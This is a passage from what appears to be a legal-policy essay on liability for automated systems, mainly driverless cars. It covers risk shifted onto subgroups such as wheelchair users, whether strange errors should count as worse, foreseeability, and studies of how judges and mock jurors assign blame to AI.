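The same dispute has returned with driverless cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that a driverless car should cause less total harm than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough. They imagine cars that halve road deaths, but the remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that the public would accept cars that kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

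They call this risk transfer, and want manufacturers to minimise or eliminate it. Their list of groups to watch includes road workers, children, cyclists, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. A 2020 report for the European Commission similarly recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

An average can also hide harm that the software does to everyone. New cars often have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. If the braking prevents more crashes than the driving software adds, the car will still compare well with the average car on the road. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. The risk-utility test works well here because the obvious alternative for comparison is the same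 car with the feature switched off.

Much of their argument, like Koopman's about the Cruise crash, is a prediction about how the public will react, which does not by itself justify a legal rule. A better reason for a rule is that pedestrians and road workers do not choose the car and may get nothing from it, unlike a passenger who accepts a small risk from an airbag in return for a larger benefit.

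### What current data show about groups

Waymo's cars do not appear to have moved risk onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as groups. The reductions Waymo reports for all three are too large to be luck. If we treat the human benchmarks as exact, even the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals for Waymo's rates are 84%, 74% and 63% below them, respectively.

Smaller groups are much harder to check. Suppose wheelchair users account for 1% of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers, or about one crash over 271 million miles. If two of Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes had involved wheelchair users, that would be about double the human rate, but chance alone would produce two or more nearly a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a doubled risk, Waymo would need about ten expected crashes, which would take nearly 3 billion miles. For small groups,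 a manufacturer would have to rely on simulations and track tests. Waymo's comparison also leaves out road workers on freeways, because it covers only surface streets.

In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained neural networks on large collections of chest X-rays. The networks were more likely to label sick patients as healthy if the patients were women, Black, under 20, or insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

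Such a difference does not by itself make anyone worse off than before. Suppose radiologists miss 100 of every 1,000 tumours in both men and women. A program that misses 30 in men and 60 in women is unequal, but it helps both groups. If it misses 120 in women, women are worse off. The study compared results between groups of patients, not with the results they would have had under other care, so it does not show which of these cases is more common.

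Some of these differences are easy to reduce. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, the disparity fell by 84%. Training the program to predict something different was therefore a plausible alternative design.

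### Safety measures that shift risk

People who defend judging safety by the average reply that almost every safety measure hurts somebody, and that banning measures that shift risk from some people to others would lead to more deaths. For example, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 5,303 people by March 2000, and by that April it had confirmed 158 deaths caused by them. If regulators had kept airbags off the market until they were safe for children, thousands of people would have died.

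But regulators could have required driver's airbags while insisting on gentler ones for passengers. The reply is a strong argument against banning a useful product, but a much weaker one against making its manufacturer pay for a harm it could have prevented.

A remedy for one group can also harm another. Kahane estimated that the redesigned airbags raised the risk of death by 15% for front passengers aged 70 or over, although this could easily be chance. For drivers, the best estimate was no change, but the confidence interval ran from a 5% fall in deaths to a 4% rise. Between 1990 and 2003, 29,361 drivers died in frontal crashes in cars with the first airbags. A 4% rise would have meant about 1,170 more deaths, several times the number of children whom airbags killed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it shows how hard it is to prove that protecting a small group does not harm a large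 one.

The number of possible groups also has no natural limit. Every new design injures somebody whom the old one would have spared, and a lawyer can describe that person as a group of one. The two people whom version B injures but version A would have spared are an example. If nobody could have identified them beforehand, and version B lowered the risk for every recognisable kind of road user, they were better off with version B until they were injured. A wheelchair user, by contrast, faced a higher risk with version B from the start. A rule about groups therefore makes sense only for groups that someone could have identified before the injury. Even then, if the new system had changed nobody's risk, a check with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about five groups in 100.

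### Three possible rules

The law could respond to a harmful average in at least three ways.

| Rule | Result for the city's cars | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|
| No group may face more risk than before | Defective | Consumer expectations, especially Masterman and Viscusi's version, which asks whether a product increased a risk that people expected it to reduce |
| No group's risk may exceed a ceiling | Depends on the ceiling | The European test of the safety people are entitled to expect |
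| The average is an answer unless the maker had a cheap fix for the group | Defective if the maker could have taught the cars to recognise wheelchairs at reasonable cost | The risk-utility test with a reasonable alternative design |

None of these matches is exact. The consumer expectations test concerns the product's performance and does not require comparing each group's risk before and after. The European test sets a minimum level of safety but gives no figure for it. The "any class of patients" rule for prescription devices has the opposite effect, since a benefit to one group can protect a design that harms the rest.

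The first and third rules differ when helping the group would injure more people elsewhere. Suppose retraining would cut injuries to wheelchair users from 20 to 5, but the cars would also brake for harmless objects and injure 18 more people in rear-end crashes. Total injuries would rise from 200 to 203. Under comment f, the retrained model would probably not qualify as an alternative, because it adds more danger than it removes. The first rule would require such a change, because it brings the risk to wheelchair users below its old level and leaves everyone else far safer than with human drivers.

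It may be reasonable to accept three extra injuries to avoid doubling the risk to disabled people. Fewer people would accept 150. A ceiling on the number of extra injuries could prevent the most extreme cases, but someone would have to set it. A regulator is better placed than a jury to do that, because it can hear from everyone affected, as NHTSA did before the 2000 rule.

For injury claims, the third rule is the most workable. It would have allowed airbags onto the market and still made manufacturers pay damages for the deaths of children whom a gentler inflator would have saved. It does not cover people injured where no acceptable fix exists, but a no-fault fund could compensate them. The rule also depends on someone having looked for the harm, because a company that never tests its cars with wheelchairs will have no record of the problem or a fix. If a company could have foreseen that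 a group would be affected and did not test for the harm, a court should not accept average safety as a defense to that group's claims.

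## Whether the strangeness of an error should count

An average can hide both whom a system injures and how. Version A of the imagined car injures 20 people per billion miles, five of them through strange errors such as driving into a white lorry. Version C makes no strange errors but injures 21. Version A is safer, yet many people would feel that those five injuries are worse than the others.

### Why a strange error might be worse

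A strange error may be a sign that the company skipped an easy precaution. People stop for lorries without effort, so a company whose car fails to stop for one seems to have neglected something basic. This is a concern about safety, but the inference is unreliable because a task that is easy for a person can be hard for a learned system. The inference is stronger when the error happens in ordinary traffic, where routine testing should have found it, and weaker when it happens during an event such as a police traffic break. If an easy precaution existed, the company is already liable under the risk-utility test for leaving it out. Strangeness then helps the court find the fault, perhaps by giving a judge a reason to order the company to disclose its test results, but it does not make the fault more serious.

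Unpredictable behaviour also leaves other people unable to protect themselves. A cyclist who sees a driver looking at a phone keeps clear, but nobody learns to keep clear of a car that might ignore a lorry. The resulting harm is a safety matter, but injury figures already include most of it, because the people who failed to get out of the way are among the injured. The figures leave out the cost of precautions. If a road crew pays someone to watch for driverless cars coming between the cones, and the watcher keeps everyone safe, that expense doesn't appear in the cars' safety record.

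Another concern is that the same error can occur across a whole fleet at once. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous error on any given day. If the chances are independent, about four cars err each day, and rarely more than ten. But if the cars all fail under the same condition, such as a new type of road sign going up across a city, all 4,000 might err on one day in 1,000 and none on the other days. The average is four a day in both cases, but the second fleet could overwhelm the city's hospitals. Real fleets fall somewhere in between. This is a safety concern, but ordinary errors can cluster too. If a fleet's cars brake slightly late in the rain, they all do so on the same wet afternoon. Clustering is therefore a reason to be careful with shared software, whether or not its errors are strange.

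Finally, a strange error weakens trust because it suggests that the system does not understand what it is doing. The injury itself is no worse, but people's reactions can still affect safety. Suppose version A's strange errors frightened some passengers back into cars with human drivers, who injure 100 people per billion miles. If more than 1.25% of the miles shifted to human drivers, total injuries would be higher than with version C. But the company loses those fares itself, so it already has a reason to prevent alarming errors. If damages rose with public alarm, a company would also pay more for the same crash in a year of bad headlines.

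### The case against a penalty for strangeness

A rule that treated strange injuries as worse could easily favour the more dangerous car. Suppose the manufacturer pays for every injury, and each strange one counts as *w* ordinary ones. Version A then costs the manufacturer as much as 15 + 5*w* ordinary injuries, and version C as much as 21. Version C is cheaper once *w* exceeds 1.2, so a 25% premium on damages for strange injuries would be enough to push the manufacturer towards the version that injures more people.

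Resemblance to human error is a poor measure of safety. Human mistakes seem normal because people are used to them. Few people are baffled when a driver falls asleep or reads messages at 60 miles an hour. A car that made only human mistakes, as often as people make them, would injure 100 people for every 20 that version A injures.

Koopman imagines driverless cars that cut deaths from 40,000 to 40, but each of the 40 happens because a car does something horrific that no human driver would have done, and that might look like deliberate killing if a person did it. Koopman thinks this outcome is unlikely and uses it to show the risk companies take when they rely on averages to win over the public. As a guide to policy, the example favours the cars, because keeping them off the road would result in 39,960 more deaths. That is not a reason to deny the 40 families compensation.

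People sometimes prefer the more dangerous option. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes experiments by Koehler and Gershoff on "betrayal aversion", a special dislike of harm from things meant to protect us. Participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They also awarded larger punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. A jury with the same attitude would award the largest damages against the products that prevent the most harm.

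### Errors that nobody foresaw

The strangest errors are the hardest to foresee, which can help the manufacturer in court even if the public finds them inexcusable. Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement covers only foreseeable risks. The European Directive gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect, although it leaves countries some room to exclude that defence.

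Whether a risk was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. "Hitting a vehicle in the road" was obviously foreseeable, but "failing to detect a white lorry from the side against a bright sky" may not have been, at least before the Tesla crash of 2016. Courts in negligence cases have often accepted the broader description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A lamp fell into the hole and exploded, badly burning a boy playing there. The House of Lords allowed his claim although nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the lorry passenger should not have to show that anyone foresaw this particular failure.

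Developers of learned systems know that their systems will make some errors they have not foreseen. In the English case about infected blood, Mr Justice Burton refused the scientific-knowledge defence because the suppliers knew that some blood carried hepatitis C, even though they could not tell which bags. But those suppliers knew what the danger was. If knowing that something will go wrong were enough, every error would count as foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

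A better approach is to ask what a manufacturer would need to know to justify each precaution. Adding thousands of pictures of pale lorries to the training data makes sense only if the manufacturer suspects that pale lorries are a problem. Radar guards against many things a camera might miss, so the manufacturer needs only a general reason to fit it. The same is true of software that slows the car when the scene looks unlike the training data.

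Another general precaution is to try each update on a few cars first. Suppose one update in ten contains a serious unknown fault, which would injure ten people before the company noticed it and withdrew the update from 4,000 cars. If the company tried each update on 400 cars first and noticed the fault just as quickly, the fault would injure only one person. The trial would prevent an average of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 injuries per update, worth $1.8 million at $2 million per injury, and the company wouldn't need to predict the fault. A court might treat the lack of a trial as negligence rather than a design defect, because a trial changes how the company releases the car, not the car itself.

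A jury may not apply these distinctions. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

### After the first incident

One reported incident usually makes the next one of the same kind foreseeable, especially when every car runs the same software. A worker injured in Waymo's second construction-zone incident would have had to argue that the eight days since the first were enough time for Waymo to respond. By November, Waymo could not have called another such incident unforeseeable.

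A foreseeable error can still be very rare. After one incident in 100 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 4 billion miles to about one in 18 million. Hand's formula uses the probability of harm, which a single incident leaves uncertain by a factor of more than 200. The company should therefore investigate at once, but it may not yet have a good reason to redesign the car, particularly if the redesign could cause other injuries.

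The first person injured by an unforeseeable error may recover nothing under section 2(b), and would then have to rely on the malfunction doctrine, the consumer expectations test or a no-fault fund, even though that injury makes it easier for later victims to sue.

### How people judge machine errors

Most experiments on blame compare a machine with a person who makes the same mistake. They can therefore reveal a prejudice against machines, but they provide little evidence of how an error's strangeness affects blame.

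Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 judges short accounts of a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare had fooled either a driver's eyes or a self-driving car's sensors. The judges read that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates. In one experiment, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, judges put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it drove itself and 43% when a person drove it. Under the states' comparative negligence rules, 67% of the judges would have let her recover something in the first case and 51% in the second.

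In the other experiment, the taxi company had accepted liability and the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. For identical injuries, they awarded an average of $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median award was $100,000 in both cases, so the difference in averages came mainly from unusually low and high awards.

Some of the difference in fault may be reasonable. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges may have seen carelessness by a team of engineers as worse than one driver's lapse, but that does not justify higher compensation for the same injury. The judges also treated human drivers unequally, with 60% putting at least half the fault on a driver called Bonnie and 43% doing so for one called Brad. A simple dislike of machines is no better a basis for law than that difference in treatment.

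If the imagined manufacturer paid for every injury its cars caused, and paid 29% more for each, its costs would rise only from 4 cents a mile to about 5. Human drivers would still pay more, 12 cents a mile, even though they pay only for the 60 in every 100 injuries that courts would blame on careless driving. But Marchant and Bazzi expect jurors to be especially harsh on cars that use "exotic" AI, and to award punitive damages more often and in larger amounts.

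*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) came closer to testing strangeness. In its second study, 317 people each read five stories about crashes in simple, novel or complex situations, with either a human or a machine driving. On a 100-point scale, the average blame was 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. A mistake in a situation that most people find simple is close to a strange error, and it attracted the most blame, but this was also true for human drivers. Machines got more blame overall, although the difference was inconclusive in simple situations. Participants seem to have objected mainly to failure at something easy, whether the driver was a human or a machine.

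The same participants thought a machine was slightly more likely than a person to make a mistake in these situations, but they still blamed the machine more. So a consumer expectations test based on what people expect might set a lower standard for machines than jurors' blame would suggest.

Other studies mostly find that people blame driverless cars more than human drivers. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found this in identical crash scenarios, according to the newsletter The Road to Autonomy. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports the same result in five of six scenarios, and the exception seems to have depended on how foreseeable the incident was. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, found it among 2,647 people when the story left out the details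 of the accident. In their study, blame also depended heavily on the effort made to prevent the crash, which is closer to what a court should examine than whether the error looked human.

The pattern can reverse when a person and a machine share the driving. Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) described crashes in which one driver was in charge and a second was supposed to correct mistakes. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, by 17 points out of 100 in the first study, which had 786 participants. The gap was 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read realistic newspaper stories.

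Awad and Levine's team feared that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers in such cases. The small national figure gives that fear little support, and the jury in *Benavides*, a case of this kind, was not lenient with Tesla. Other research on shared driving is mixed. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment in which people mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports the opposite tendency.

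### How much safety people demand

In three studies, Shariff and colleagues asked 4,566 Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. In the first study, only 11% would accept a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In the third, with 1,925 people, the average participant wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%.

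People demand so much safety from driverless cars partly because they overrate their own driving. In the second study, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. In the third, the researchers told half the participants about this common illusion. Those participants rated themselves about 12 percentage points lower and asked for less safety from human drivers, but their demands on driverless cars did not change significantly.

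These answers help predict how quickly people will adopt driverless cars, although what people say about a hypothetical ride may differ from what they do. The answers are a poor basis for a legal standard, because anyone may refuse a ride for any reason, whereas a finding of defect makes a company pay. The questions also concerned only overall safety, so the answers don't show that people would accept more injuries to avoid strange ones.

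### Mock jurors and the missing defendant

People's reactions to AI can also hurt the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror divided the fault in two of four stories about generative AI, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Thirty-six percent of the jurors put some of the fault on the AI system itself in at least one story.

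The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user rather than to the company that had deployed it. Much of this happened because jurors increased everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 cases the company got less than its proportional share.

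One juror, for example, first put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. In the second round, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. If the victim had lost $100,000, compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000 in a state that deducts the victim's share. In the few states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, a juror who raised the victim's share from zero to 1% would eliminate the award.

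These were short written stories without lawyers, experts or deliberation, so the size of the effect in real trials is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the victim collect the whole award from any defendant who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. That would protect a victim when the fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim. A judge could handle both cases by instructing jurors to count the system's share of the fault as the company's.
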